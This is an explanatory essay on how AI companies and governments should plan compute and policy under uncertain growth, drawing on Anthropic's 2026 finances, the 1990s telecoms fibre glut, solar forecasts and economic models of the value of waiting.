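Growth in the first quarter of 2026 exceeded even the 10x assumption. It ran at an annual rate of 80x, roughly a tripling in three months, compared with a 1.8-fold rise at 10x a year. "I hope that 80-times growth doesn't continue," Amodei said, as quoted by Parekh in *AI: Anthropic's AI Compute Constraints throttling growth*. He said it was too hard to handle and that he wanted "some more normal numbers".

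Customers noticed the shortage, and by early April paying users were running into usage limits and outages, according to Axios. Tech Brew's *the great compute crunch* (2026) adds that Anthropic had begun metering use on weekdays between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m. Eastern time. In its prospectus for selling shares to the public, Anthropic later admitted that it had "significantly underestimated our compute requirements". The shortage had held back both product development and sales, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO*.

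Anthropic rented what computing capacity it could find, including all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that belongs to its rival SpaceX. It has since enlarged the arrangement. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic will pay up to $120.5 billion over contracts that run into 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. That monthly payment is more than half of what Anthropic earned per month in the third quarter.

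Anthropic's third-quarter results also show the cost of buying too little computing power. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Anthropic mainly blamed computing power bought on short contracts, which it said cost significantly more than capacity from its long-term deals. Excluding share-based pay and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations, it still made a profit, but its margin fell from 19% to 15%.

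Growth had slowed sharply by then. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* gives revenue of $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. Nolan puts the third at $17 billion. Revenue rose about 144% in the second quarter, an annual rate of 35x, but only 47% in the third, an annual rate of 4.7x. In nine months the rate went from far above 10x to slightly below 5x. Amodei had said that a company built for 10x growth would go bankrupt at 5x. Third-quarter revenue was still twelve times what it had been a year earlier, however.

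If Anthropic had bought for 10x growth, the capacity would have been very useful in the spring of 2026, but the decision was about the end of 2027. The third quarter's revenue amounts to $68 billion a year. Even if revenue kept growing at 4.7x a year, it would reach roughly $570 billion a year by the end of 2027, which would cover little more than half of a $1 trillion bill. Reaching $1 trillion would take growth of about 7x a year from the third-quarter pace.

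A purchase between the two would probably have been better than Anthropic's. Nobody outside the company can say how much better, because the results show what it paid for rented capacity but not how many customers it lost.

### Anthropic's commitments in December 2026

Anthropic has since committed to far more. Before its shares began trading in November, it disclosed $900.9 billion in obligations, mostly for computing power and infrastructure. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in arrangements without fixed amounts.

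Anthropic now bears much of the risk that its customers avoid. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, explains that the company owes much of the money for compute no matter how little capacity it uses, while many of its customers can cut their spending or leave with little or no notice. In June it had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, roughly 1% of the obligations it disclosed in the autumn. It has been offering business customers lower prices if they commit to several years and a minimum spend.

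The timing of the payments makes the total less alarming. International Business Times' *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B* reports that about $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. At the end of September Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, which alone could cover the first year's payments almost twice.

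The payments average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. The table compares that amount with what revenue would be if it grew from the third quarter's pace at each of three rates.

| Yearly revenue growth | Revenue pace in October 2027 | Compared with a $117 billion bill |
|---|---|---|
| None | $68 billion | $49 billion short |
| 2x | About $150 billion | Covered, with about $30 billion over |
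| 10x | About $900 billion | Covered more than seven times |

Wages, marketing and other costs would take some of the surplus in the 2x case, but revenue would double again within a year. If revenue stopped growing, less than three years of such bills would use up the reserves. On these figures, Anthropic could survive the commitments it has made if its revenue doubled every year. Observer reports that Anthropic forecasts revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, which would require growth of only about 1.75x a year from the third-quarter pace.

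Ruin is still possible. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that slower growth could leave it short of cash and raise the risk of default. A price war could do the same even if usage kept rising. Price cuts and discounts already reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, according to Nolan. If prices fell by half, each dollar of serving capacity in Amodei's example would bring in $1.50 instead of $3, and the newsvendor threshold would rise from one third to two thirds.

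The contracts also last much longer than anyone can forecast. Anthropic's deal with Amazon lasts ten years, about twice as long as a typical cloud contract, and one data centre lease lasts twenty. Corey Quinn, an adviser on cloud spending quoted in Mint, thinks the Amazon contract is almost certain to be renegotiated before it ends. That might rescue Anthropic from a bad forecast, but a supplier has little reason to offer easier terms unless its customer would otherwise go bankrupt. Zvi notes that Anthropic's bonds are rated one notch below investment grade, which shows that lenders see some danger.

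### Revenue is not capability

All of these growth rates are for Anthropic's revenue. The capability of its models did not grow at an annual rate of 80x in early 2026 or slow to 4.7x in the summer. METR's measurements of public models showed time horizons still growing about tenfold a year in November.

Revenue can grow faster than capability when a model becomes good enough for a large group of customers, who all start paying at about the same time. It can also grow more slowly. Zvi attributes the weak third quarter partly to models that customers liked less than OpenAI's, to concerns about how one of Anthropic's models retained data, and perhaps to the time of year. If several companies sell equally good models, capability could grow tenfold a year while competition passes nearly all the benefit to customers through lower prices. Revenue is also limited by the capacity to serve customers,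 so a company short of chips will grow more slowly than demand would allow.

A buyer of chips should use another measure, the amount of computing power its customers will need. If customers brought ten times as many tasks and better software cut the computing power per task by 40%, the company would need six times as much capacity. A planner who read "10x" off a chart of time horizons and ordered ten times as many chips would be assuming that usage grows exactly as fast as capability and that efficiency doesn't change, neither of which has been true of Anthropic.

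### What the other companies bought

OpenAI made a bigger bet on capacity than Anthropic, which had planned on more conservative assumptions. Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* reports that OpenAI presented its computing power as an advantage to attract investors. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* converts the electrical capacity OpenAI disclosed into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and estimates that Anthropic had significantly less at the end of 2025. An expert interviewed in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* thought so much computing power would keep OpenAI powerful even if it stopped developing good models.

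Even so, OpenAI ran short of computing power. Tech Brew reports that in the spring of 2026 OpenAI dropped its Sora video model, partly to free up capacity, and set daily limits for some subscribers. Google had restricted free access to its Gemini 3 model in November 2025 after a surge in demand. Both companies had bought much more computing power than Anthropic and still had to ration their services, so Anthropic's shortage cannot have come only from excessive caution.

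It is harder to tell how OpenAI would fare if growth fell short. Tom's Hardware reports that the company has filed its prospectus confidentially and does not expect to list its shares in 2026, so outsiders cannot compare its payments with its reserves as they can for Anthropic.

Google and Microsoft face a different risk because they build capacity partly to rent it to AI companies. Anthropic has promised to pay Google at least $121.3 billion for cloud services and Microsoft at least $47.2 billion. If demand for AI disappoints, Anthropic must still pay for the idle machines under these contracts. Google and Microsoft also have large businesses outside AI that could absorb a loss, so they are closer than Anthropic to the buyer that the newsvendor rule assumes.

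The protection lasts only while the customer stays in business. Google expects to own about 13% of Anthropic and has guaranteed $19 billion of Anthropic's rent on data centre space in Kentucky. If Anthropic failed, Google would lose the largest payments it receives from the company and the value of its stake, and would have to pay the rent or a termination fee. These losses would come together, probably when few other customers wanted the capacity. Much of the telecoms boom of the late 1990s depended on similar ties between suppliers and their customers.

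*Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that Meta is seeking to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, its largest such sale ever, while SpaceX has agreed to lease AI chips and servers in a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo. If growth doesn't come, Meta would have wasted its shareholders' money but would owe them no payment on any fixed date, whereas SpaceX would still have to make its lease payments. Selling shares is expensive for existing owners if AI capability grows tenfold a year, since they give up part of a very large gain, but it removes one way a wrong forecast can lead to bankruptcy.

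### Is over-preparing the cheaper mistake for governments?

Governments can likewise prepare too much or too little for advanced AI. RAND's researchers consider unneeded preparation much less harmful than being caught unprepared. Sarma and colleagues compare AI with a crisis over Taiwan or an attack on the scale of 11 September 2001. Defence planners prepare for such events even when they think them unlikely, without waiting for everyone to agree on a probability.

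Sarma and colleagues also argue that preparation is rarely a complete waste. Plans for a demanding scenario often produce tools that work in easier ones. For example, a team trained to investigate AI-assisted cyberattacks can also investigate ordinary ones. This lowers Co in the newsvendor rule. They add that planners tend to favour futures that are comfortable to think about, so deliberately planning for inconvenient ones may only correct an existing bias.

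The rule can be written for a government as follows. Suppose preparation costs C in either world, and a fast-moving crisis would do harm H, of which preparation would prevent a fraction e. Preparing is worth the cost when:

p > C ÷ (e × H)

A government could spend $1 billion preparing for a crisis that would cause $100 billion of harm. If preparation would prevent half of that harm, a 2% chance of the crisis is enough to justify the spending. If it would prevent only 2%, the chance must be at least 50%. If it would prevent less than 1%, no probability justifies the spending. Most public argument focuses on the size of the possible disaster, but the government can't use that to decide whether to prepare without also estimating the share of the harm that preparation would prevent.

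Some of RAND's own observations weaken the case for over-preparing. Sarma and colleagues complain that forecasts seldom help officials because they leave out how a decision would change the outcome. For example, an official who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given policy would make it less likely. Sarma and colleagues also accept that many preparations may not be ready in time if AGI arrives very soon. This is a reason to expect a slow programme to have a low e in the very scenario it is meant for.

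C can also be larger than the budget suggests. An unused emergency plan costs little beyond the salaries of the people who wrote it, but an unnecessary strict licensing rule delays useful medicines and software every year it stays in force. Sarma and colleagues accept that a government official and a venture capitalist may read the same forecast and weigh security against innovation differently. Governments could also make the unequal-cost argument about pandemics, solar storms and many other dangers. They can't pay to prepare for them all, so they have to compare how much harm a dollar would prevent in each case.

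Preparing too much could have ruined Anthropic, so it had good reason to buy less than the newsvendor rule suggested. For governments, the risk of ruin is usually a reason to prepare more. A state can recover from a wasted billion dollars far more easily than from a disabled power grid or the loss of control over a powerful AI system, so it has reason to prepare even when p is below the threshold. This argument is strongest for cheap measures that could work in time, such as emergency plans and staff who can test models. It is much weaker for a policy that could itself do lasting damage, such as rushing an unreliable AI system into the armed forces for fear that a rival will do so first.

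## What happened when telecoms companies built for tenfold growth?

In the late 1990s, more than a dozen companies built long-distance fibre-optic networks because they believed internet traffic was growing more than tenfold a year. Traffic was roughly doubling each year, so they had planned for something like the 10x world when they were in the 2x world. Most long-distance data carriers went bankrupt.

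### Two years of tenfold growth

Most of the evidence about the traffic comes from Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who ran a research department at AT&T Labs at the time. The table's estimates come from his *Internet growth myths* and cover American backbones, the long-distance links that connect smaller networks.

| December | Terabytes a month | Yearly growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|
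| 1990 | 1.0 | |
| 1994 | 16.3 | 2.0x |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 9.6x |
| 1998 | 5,000 to 8,000 | 1.8x to 2.3x |
| 2000 | 20,000 to 35,000 | About 2x |

In 1995 and 1996, internet traffic doubled about every 3.7 months, almost the pace METR reported for time horizons in November 2026. Dreazen's 2002 Wall Street Journal article, *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, attributes this growth to web browsers and flat-rate pricing, which turned the internet from a tool for academics into a service for the general public, a change that could happen only once.

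The figures up to 1994 are measurements, because the US government funded the backbone and published its traffic data. Later figures are extrapolated from limited evidence because private operators seldom released theirs. Odlyzko uses "doubling" loosely, for growth of anywhere from 70% to 150% a year. The consulting firm RHK thought traffic was tripling, but no careful estimate came close to tenfold growth.

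Good records from one link support the same conclusion. Traffic from the United States to SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, grew 88% a year between May 1996 and February 2001. When SWITCH tripled the congested link's capacity in December 1998, traffic jumped briefly, then went back to growing at its usual rate. This is evidence against the industry's belief that customers would fill whatever capacity it built.

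### An arithmetic check

Odlyzko's *Internet growth* showed that anyone could have ruled out the faster rate without company data. Traffic that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year and almost 17 million-fold in six. The backbones carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994, so they would have carried about 240 million a month by the end of 2000. Even if the world had 500 million internet users, a generous estimate, each would have needed 1.5 million bits a second around the clock. Most users had modems that could send at most 28,000 bits a second, and typically used them for less than an hour a day.

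The more common version of the claim, that traffic doubled every 100 days, implies growth of 12.6x a year. It fails the same check, because six years at that rate would have required about 360,000 bits a second for each user, 13 times what the modem could carry.

### How the claim spread

Dreazen traces the 100-day figure to a 1997 paper by the internet company Inktomi, which quoted Mike O'Dell, chief scientist of UUNET, a large network operator owned by the telecoms company WorldCom. The figure was already out of date, because the spurt had ended by then. In April 1998 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy* stated it twice, once crediting UUNET. Federal regulators repeated it too, and Dreazen found that WorldCom was the only source for either agency. In late 2000 James Crowe, the head of the network builder Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling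 every three or four months, and that this proved the supply of fibre could not keep up.

Part of the trouble was that people confused traffic with capacity. In an email of November 2000, reprinted in *pretty cool paper re "myth of Internet growth numbers"*, O'Dell agreed that traffic was only doubling each year. But he wrote that UUNET's capacity had to double about every four months, or grow eightfold a year, to keep up. UUNET measured capacity as the speed of each line multiplied by its length in miles. O'Dell argued that a growing network needs more and longer connections because every city on it has to reach every other.

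For a while this was roughly true of UUNET. It measured capacity in OC-12 miles, each a mile of line carrying 622 million bits a second. UUNET's own maps show its American backbone growing from 5,281 OC-12 miles in mid-1997 to 268,794 in mid-1999, or about 7x a year. But if capacity grows eightfold each year while traffic doubles, the network has four times as much capacity per unit of traffic after one year and 64 times as much after three. A company expanding into new cities might briefly need capacity to outgrow traffic like this, but no company could need it for long, because there is a limit to how far a message travels across a country.

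O'Dell still expected the pace to continue. In *The future of the Internet*, at a Stanford symposium in May 2000, he said UUNET was planning to expand its network by a factor of one million to ten million in five years, or 16x to 25x a year. He added that his job was to have the capacity ready, and the sales staff's job was to make sure there was demand for it. Other UUNET managers did not distinguish capacity from traffic. The company's chief operating officer told the Washington Post in September 2000 that internet usage had doubled every three months for five years.

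Many engineers knew the claim was false. In 2010 Odlyzko asked members of a network operators' mailing list what they had believed, and posted a summary titled *off-topic: summary on Internet traffic growth myths*. Newcomers at small firms had often accepted the claim because their own traffic sometimes grew that fast. Veterans at large firms could tell it was wrong from equipment deliveries and the traffic they exchanged with UUNET. They kept quiet, some out of loyalty to colleagues and some because the claim helped them get money for expansion.

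AT&T had the same problem. Its internet division told customers that internet traffic grew tenfold a year, until some of them asked why the company's own researchers said twofold. AT&T's own traffic was growing about fourfold a year, so if the researchers were right, the company was gaining market share instead of losing it. Odlyzko noticed that many of the managers were nevertheless disappointed, because a story about falling behind had helped them get resources from head office.

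### Capacity and demand by 2001

Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, companies increased the miles of long-distance fibre in the United States fivefold. Better optical equipment also increased the capacity of each fibre 100-fold. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold while demand grew about fourfold, according to Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash*.

Demand grew so little because the internet used only a tenth of long-distance bandwidth in 1997. The table uses Odlyzko's figures for the share and yearly growth of each kind of traffic to project bandwidth four years forward, with the 1997 total set at 100.

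| Traffic | 1997 | Yearly growth | 2001 | 2001 if the internet had grown 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 10 | 100% | 160 | 100,000 |
| Private data lines | 45 | 40% | 173 | 173 |
| Voice calls | 45 | 10% | 66 | 66 |
| Total | 100 | | 399 | About 100,200 |

If the internet had grown tenfold a year, as the builders believed, total demand would have risen about 1,000-fold. The 500-fold increase in capacity was cautious by that standard, since it would have met only half the demand.

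Dreazen reports that only 2.7% of the installed fibre was in use by 2002. This makes the waste look worse than it was, because a company that has already dug a trench can add spare strands cheaply. Prices are a better guide. The Los Angeles Times' *Telecom's Fiber Pipe Dream* (2002) reports that a line carrying 155 million bits a second between New York and London cost about $14 million upfront in 1997 and $350,000 five years later. Deseret News reported in February 2002 that some analysts doubted there was a true glut, because many routes between big cities were filling up and few homes had fast connections. But falling prices had already ruined companies that needed the income to pay interest on their debts.

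By March 2002 more than thirty telecoms companies had gone bankrupt, according to congressional testimony by the investment analyst Scott Cleland. Cleland (2002), in *Global Crossing’s Bankruptcy*, puts the combined stock-market value of the leading data carriers and their equipment suppliers at $69 billion at the start of 1996, $1.35 trillion at the start of 2000 and $212 billion by March 2002. WorldCom was failing by the autumn, with more than $7.4 billion of accounting irregularities. Level 3’s shares lost more than 95% of their value, but the company survived with the help of $500 million from investors led by Warren Buffett.

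Estimates of the money wasted depend on what they include. The Los Angeles Times says the new companies spent $50 billion or more on their cables. Odlyzko (2008), in *Technology manias*, estimates that investment in the whole American telecoms boom was about $150 billion, of which about $100 billion was wasted on long-distance fibre.

### Global Crossing

Global Crossing went bankrupt even though its forecast of demand was about right. The financier Gary Winnick founded it in 1997 and raised $750 million in 70 days for an 8,700-mile cable linking the United States with Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. No single company had built an undersea cable with private investors' money before. Customers quickly bought the capacity.

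Odlyzko, who learned of the business plan while advising on lawsuits after the crash, says that it assumed demand would double each year. It also assumed that rivals would struggle to get undersea fibre, cable-laying ships and permits. The second assumption was wrong, because competitors and investors who believed in tenfold growth found the ships and the money.

Capacity in use between the United States and Europe had grown nearly 80-fold by the spring of 2002. Doubling every year for five years would have raised demand 32-fold. The New York to London price fell to a fortieth of its 1997 level, so if a company had sold 32 times as much capacity at the new price, its revenue would have fallen by 20%. Global Crossing had made other mistakes, including an expensive expansion on land and dubious accounting. It filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, listing $22.4 billion in assets, according to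 CBS News. Two Asian companies later bid $250 million for it, as the Los Angeles Times' *Asia Global Crossing Files for Bankruptcy* reported.

A plan can therefore fail in the 2x world because others have bet on the 10x world. A company that sells capacity should test its plan against a 2x world in which its rivals have built for tenfold growth and prices have collapsed. Its customers would benefit, since they could buy the surplus capacity cheaply.

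Odlyzko lists the gap between Global Crossing's 2x and WorldCom's 10x growth figures among the warning signs that investors could have noticed at the time. Both companies were raising money from the same markets, and at least one of the figures had to be badly wrong.

### Solar power, where forecasts were too low

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, made the opposite mistake about solar power. The figures below come from Unearthed's *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), published by the campaign group Greenpeace, and from the German broadcaster DW.

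| Solar capacity, in gigawatts | IEA outlook | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Added in 2015 (outlooks of 2002 to 2010) | 1 to 5 | 50 |
| Added in 2017 (outlook of 2010) | Under 10 | 98.9 |
| Total installed by 2017 (outlook of 2010) | About 85 | About 400 |

According to Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the IEA raised the starting point of each new outlook to match the latest solar installations, then assumed that yearly installations would stay flat. The telecoms companies had made the opposite error, projecting growth that had already stopped.

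The IEA answers that its main scenario shows where current policies would lead and is not a forecast. That is a fair distinction, but even the most progressive of its other scenarios were far too low, according to pv magazine's *IEA's World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025). A planner who had tested a power station against every scenario would still have been unprepared for the growth in solar.

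Actual capacity in 2017 was 4.7 times the outlook's figure, but a yearly growth multiple only about 25% higher than the outlook's was enough to produce that gap over seven years. By comparison, the telecoms companies' yearly multiple was wrong by a factor of six.

The cost of underestimating solar is harder to isolate. In November 2015 the German utility E.ON wrote off €8.3 billion, equal to half its remaining market value, and Fortune (2015) blamed generous subsidies for renewables and other political decisions. McKinsey's *Beyond the storm* estimates that Europe's large listed utilities lost about €500 billion of value after 2008, but it attributes this to a weak economy as well as changes in the industry. A better solar forecast would have prevented only part of these losses.

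General Electric's losses are more closely linked to a wrong forecast. The company had bet heavily on gas turbines, and it lost $193 billion, or 74%, of its market value between 2016 and 2018. IEEFA, a research institute that favours the move away from fossil fuels, attributes much of this to the collapse in orders for new fossil-fuel power stations, alongside other management errors. Utility Dive reports that General Electric admitted it had misjudged demand, and that in 2019 it expected the yearly turbine market to be less than half the size it had once predicted.

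The turbine business later recovered strongly. It listed as part of a separate company in April 2024, and that company's shares have since risen by nearly 250%, according to Fortune. General Electric survived long enough to benefit, but most of the long-distance data carriers did not. The difference is probably due as much to the carriers' debts as to the direction of the error.

### What carries over to AI

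The shortage of AI computing power in 2026 is weak evidence that a glut won't follow. Network operators were also short of capacity in 1997, when equipment makers could not meet their demand. The replies Odlyzko collected suggest that this was one reason traffic growth slowed. The 100-day claim was becoming false in 1997 and 1998, but the rush to add capacity in those years made it more believable.

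The evidence for fast growth is better this time. Nobody published data to support the 100-day figure after 1996, whereas METR publishes its measurements and outsiders have rechecked them. METR's tenfold trend also goes back to about 2024, so it has lasted longer than the internet's spurt. But the trend measures what models can do, not how much computing power customers will pay for. The telecoms mistake is easy to repeat when estimating that demand. Data centres under construction are evidence of what builders expect, as UUNET's OC-12 miles were.

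Odlyzko's check also works on AI revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was running at $68 billion a year. Three more years of tenfold growth would take it to $68 trillion, well above the roughly $50 trillion people earn in wages worldwide. Revenue growth at that rate therefore has to slow within three years, whatever happens to capability, while time horizons have no equally obvious ceiling.

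AI companies also depend on equipment that ages faster. According to *The Capex Cycle*, a research note of June 2026, short-lived hardware makes up a larger share of the cost of AI data centres than it did of fibre networks. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys 1.49 times as much chip performance each year, which gives a rough idea of the effect. If a company builds for two years of tenfold yearly growth in demand for computing power, but demand only doubles each year, it will have 25 times the chips it needs, and demand will take another 4.6 years to catch up. By then, new chips would provide the same computing power for about a sixth of the original price.

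Fibre also fell in price, as seen in the New York to London figures, but new equipment at each end could make an old strand carry far more data. Someone who bought a bankrupt network cheaply therefore had something that could stay useful for years. Better software can get more out of an old chip, but the chip still uses as much electricity as before. The parts of a data centre most like fibre are the building and its grid connection.

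The new telecoms companies borrowed heavily, whereas *The Capex Cycle* finds that companies pay for most of the AI build-out with cash from their day-to-day business. That is more reassuring about Google and Microsoft than about Anthropic, whose $900.9 billion of disclosed obligations is about six times what Odlyzko counts for the whole American telecoms boom, though the payments are spread over many years and a dollar buys less now. Suppliers are also exposed. In *Circular Financing*, Tunguz (2025) compares Nvidia's promise to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, one of its largest customers, with the equipment maker Lucent's financing of its buyers in the 1990s. Lucent's market value fell from $230 billion to $16 billion in a little over two years.

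The length of the contract mattered most to customers. Telecoms companies sold undersea capacity on 25-year contracts, but Odlyzko calculated that a buyer whose traffic doubled every year would need almost ten times as much capacity within three years. By then the old line would hardly be worth keeping, so he advised buyers to spread its cost over three years instead of 25. That was the right advice for twofold yearly growth, but a company whose needs grew tenfold a year would have outgrown the line about as much after only one year.

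## When should a planner wait, and what should make the plan change?

Waiting makes sense when a choice is hard to undo and useful information will arrive soon, provided the delay does less harm than the mistake it might prevent. A telecoms customer who signed a 25-year contract in 1997 gave up the chance to see where prices were going, while a one-year contract would have let them move to a cheaper line as prices fell. A planner who waits also has to choose in advance which observations will end the wait, and these must arrive early enough to act on.

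### What waiting is worth

Economists first worked this out for land. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a choice between developing a tract of wild land now and preserving it for the time being. Development is permanent, but preserved land can still be developed later. If the owner expects to learn more about what the land is worth, preserving it has a benefit that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model, in which the benefit is:

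value of learning = average of the best results − best of the average results

The planner finds the first term by taking the best option's result in each future and averaging those results, and the second by averaging each option's results across the futures and taking the highest average. The first term is never smaller than the second, even for a planner who doesn't mind risk.

Suppose the insurer thinks the 2x and 10x worlds are equally likely. If it knew which world it was in before choosing between options A (10, −4) and B (−8, 30), it would make $20 million on average. If it chose today, it would pick B and make $11 million on average, so learning which world it is in is worth $9 million. Option C's original results, (7, 20), are also what the insurer would make if it waited a year and then picked the right system. The delay would cost it $3 million in the 2x world and $10 million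 in the 10x world, or $6.5 million on average, leaving a net gain of $2.5 million over choosing B today. The worsened results, (3, 8), are what it would make if it waited too long. That delay would cost $14.5 million on average, so the insurer would do better to choose B today.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar measure for business investment. Fisher argues that it is formally equivalent to the one for land. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the two more carefully: the measure for land gives the value of learning, like the insurer's $9 million, while Dixit and Pindyck's gives the net value of postponing, like the insurer's $2.5 million.

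Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a firm that can build a factory for $800. The factory would make one widget a year forever at no running cost. Widgets sell for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the factory's output is worth $1,100, so building now earns $300. But if the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, it has an even chance of earning $850, which is worth $386 today. Being able to wait is therefore worth $86.

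Waiting isn't always better, even in this example. If the factory cost less than $642, the first year's income would outweigh the risk of a mistake. Pindyck adds that a firm may have no time to wait if a rival is about to enter a market with room for only one producer, or if a patent is about to expire.

OECD's *Quasi-option value* lists three conditions under which waiting has this value: uncertainty, an irreversible choice, and an opportunity to learn. It warns that delay can also do permanent damage. A government that postpones action on climate change avoids spending money it can't recover, but the warming continues. A government that postpones rules on dangerous AI abilities has the same problem. The OECD also describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which the value of waiting mattered much less than accurate basic estimates of the forests' worth. The insurer should likewise check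 its estimates for A and B before it spends much time working out when to choose.

### Why only bad news counts

The economist Ben Bernanke, who later ran the US Federal Reserve, reduced the timing decision to a comparison. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, advises an investor to commit now only if:

cost of delay > probability that committing proves a mistake × size of the mistake

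In Pindyck's example, waiting a year costs the firm $27.30, which is the first year's $100 of income minus what it saves by paying for the factory a year later. Building now has an even chance of being a mistake that would cost $227.30 in today's money, so the expected loss is about $113.60. That is more than the cost of waiting, again by about $86, so the firm should wait.

The size of the possible price rise doesn't affect the gain from waiting. If the higher price were $250 instead of $150, building now would be worth $800 and waiting would be worth $886, so the gain would still be $86. But if the lower price were $20 instead of $50, the gain would rise to $236. When the price goes up, the firm builds the factory whether or not it has waited, so waiting can change its decision only when the price goes down. Maoz calls this the "Bad News Principle" and credits it to the published 1983 version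 of Bernanke's paper.

For a company considering buying capacity for tenfold growth, the bad news would be twofold growth. Under Bernanke's rule, it should decide whether to wait based on how much it would lose in the 2x world, regardless of how much it might profit in the 10x world. But his model takes the cost of delay as given, and with AI that cost depends on the growth rate. The insurer loses $10 million by waiting a year in the 10x world but only $3 million in the 2x world. The possibility of fast growth is therefore a reason to hurry, because it raises the expected cost of waiting.

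Bernanke also points out that uncertainty is no reason to wait if nothing will reduce it soon. A planner who doesn't expect to know more about AI growth in a year should decide today.

Companies seem to hold back investment when they are uncertain. CFO (2013) describes a study in which Luke Stein and Elizabeth Stone used share option prices to measure the uncertainty facing 3,965 American firms between 1996 and 2011. Investment fell by one percentage point for every ten-point rise in uncertainty. They attributed about half of the fall in investment during the 2008–09 financial crisis to uncertainty. This is evidence that firms wait, but it doesn't show that they benefited from waiting.

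### When a long lead time favours starting early

Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange argued in 1996 that the case for waiting weakens when construction takes years. CFO explains the reasoning with houses. A builder who starts early has more to gain than to lose, because only builders who started years earlier benefit if property prices rise sharply, and a builder can often shelve or sell an unfinished project if prices fall.

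A change to Pindyck's example shows when this works. Suppose the factory takes a year to build, and the firm pays only on completion and can walk away without paying. If the firm starts now, it has an even chance of making $850 a year from now, which is worth $386 today. If it waits to see the price before starting, it has the same chance a year later, which is worth $351 today, so it should start now.

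If the firm has to pay the whole $800 at the start, waiting becomes the better choice: it is worth $318, while starting now is worth $200. The two are worth the same if the firm pays a deposit of about $70 at the start and can still cancel the rest. A long lead time is therefore a reason to start early only if the firm can avoid most of the cost when the news is bad.

Bar-Ilan and Strange's figures overstated the effect. Sødal (2001), in *Entry, Exit and Scrapping Decisions with Investment Lags*, found that they had confused how much prices vary in a year with how much they vary over the whole construction period, which affected all their numerical results. In Sødal's corrected figures, production without uncertainty is worthwhile once the product's price reaches 1.025. If the price typically varies by about 20% a year, a firm that can build instantly should wait for a price of 1.405, and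 a firm that needs six years should start at 1.145. The lag removes about two-thirds of the extra price that the firm should wait for. The lag would have to be unrealistically long to make starting below 1.025 sensible, as Bar-Ilan and Strange had reported it could be.

The effect is smaller still for expensive assets. Sødal calculates that with a realistic three-year lag, the price at which a company should order an oil tanker falls by only 1.2%. A data centre is probably more like the tanker than the cheap factory, because the owner spends most of the money on buildings and chips before the first customer arrives.

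The argument for starting early is stronger for a company that has to meet its customers' demand. Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello (2000), in *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, modelled an electricity company that pays a penalty for every unit of demand it can't meet. When a power station takes one year to build, greater uncertainty makes the company wait longer and then build a bigger one. When it takes eight years, uncertainty has much less effect on the plan, and can even lead the company to build slightly earlier and smaller. Using a simpler model, Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, also found that uncertainty discourages investment when building time is short, but can encourage it over some range when building time is long enough.

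Bar-Ilan and colleagues also prove that in their model the company's next order should depend on its installed capacity plus what is under construction. An AI company that orders chips whenever its current machines are full, without counting the chips already on order, will buy too many.

### Signposts and pathways

A plan that allows for waiting needs signposts, observations chosen in advance to show which scenario is unfolding. They are central to assumption-based planning, a method that James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed for the US Army. The planner starts with an existing plan, lists the assumptions it depends on, and picks out those that could plausibly fail within the plan's lifetime. For each one, the planner chooses a signpost that would give early warning, an action to make the assumption more likely to hold, and a hedge in case it fails.

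The insurer's option A assumes that agents won't be able to handle a disputed claim unaided before the end of 2029. A suitable signpost is the agents' success rate on a set of old disputed claims. The insurer can't do much to keep the assumption true, since it doesn't control AI progress. It could hedge by insisting on a clause that lets it end the software contract early.

Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues, water management researchers in the Netherlands, took the idea further in 2013 with a method called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. The planner works out the conditions under which each possible action would stop meeting its goals, known as the action's tipping point. The planner then maps which actions could follow and where it is possible to switch between them. The conditions at a tipping point are the same in every scenario, but they arrive on different dates.

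London's flood defences are the best-known example of this kind of planning. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, has protected the city since the early 1980s. In 2012 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published the Thames Estuary 2100 plan for the city's future defences. The plan assumes a sea-level rise of about 90 centimetres by 2100, but planners can adapt it to a rise of up to 2.7 metres. It begins with maintaining and improving the existing defences, which is useful however fast the sea rises. Larger works come later, including higher river walls and possibly a new barrier, and the Agency sets aside land for them long before deciding whether to build.

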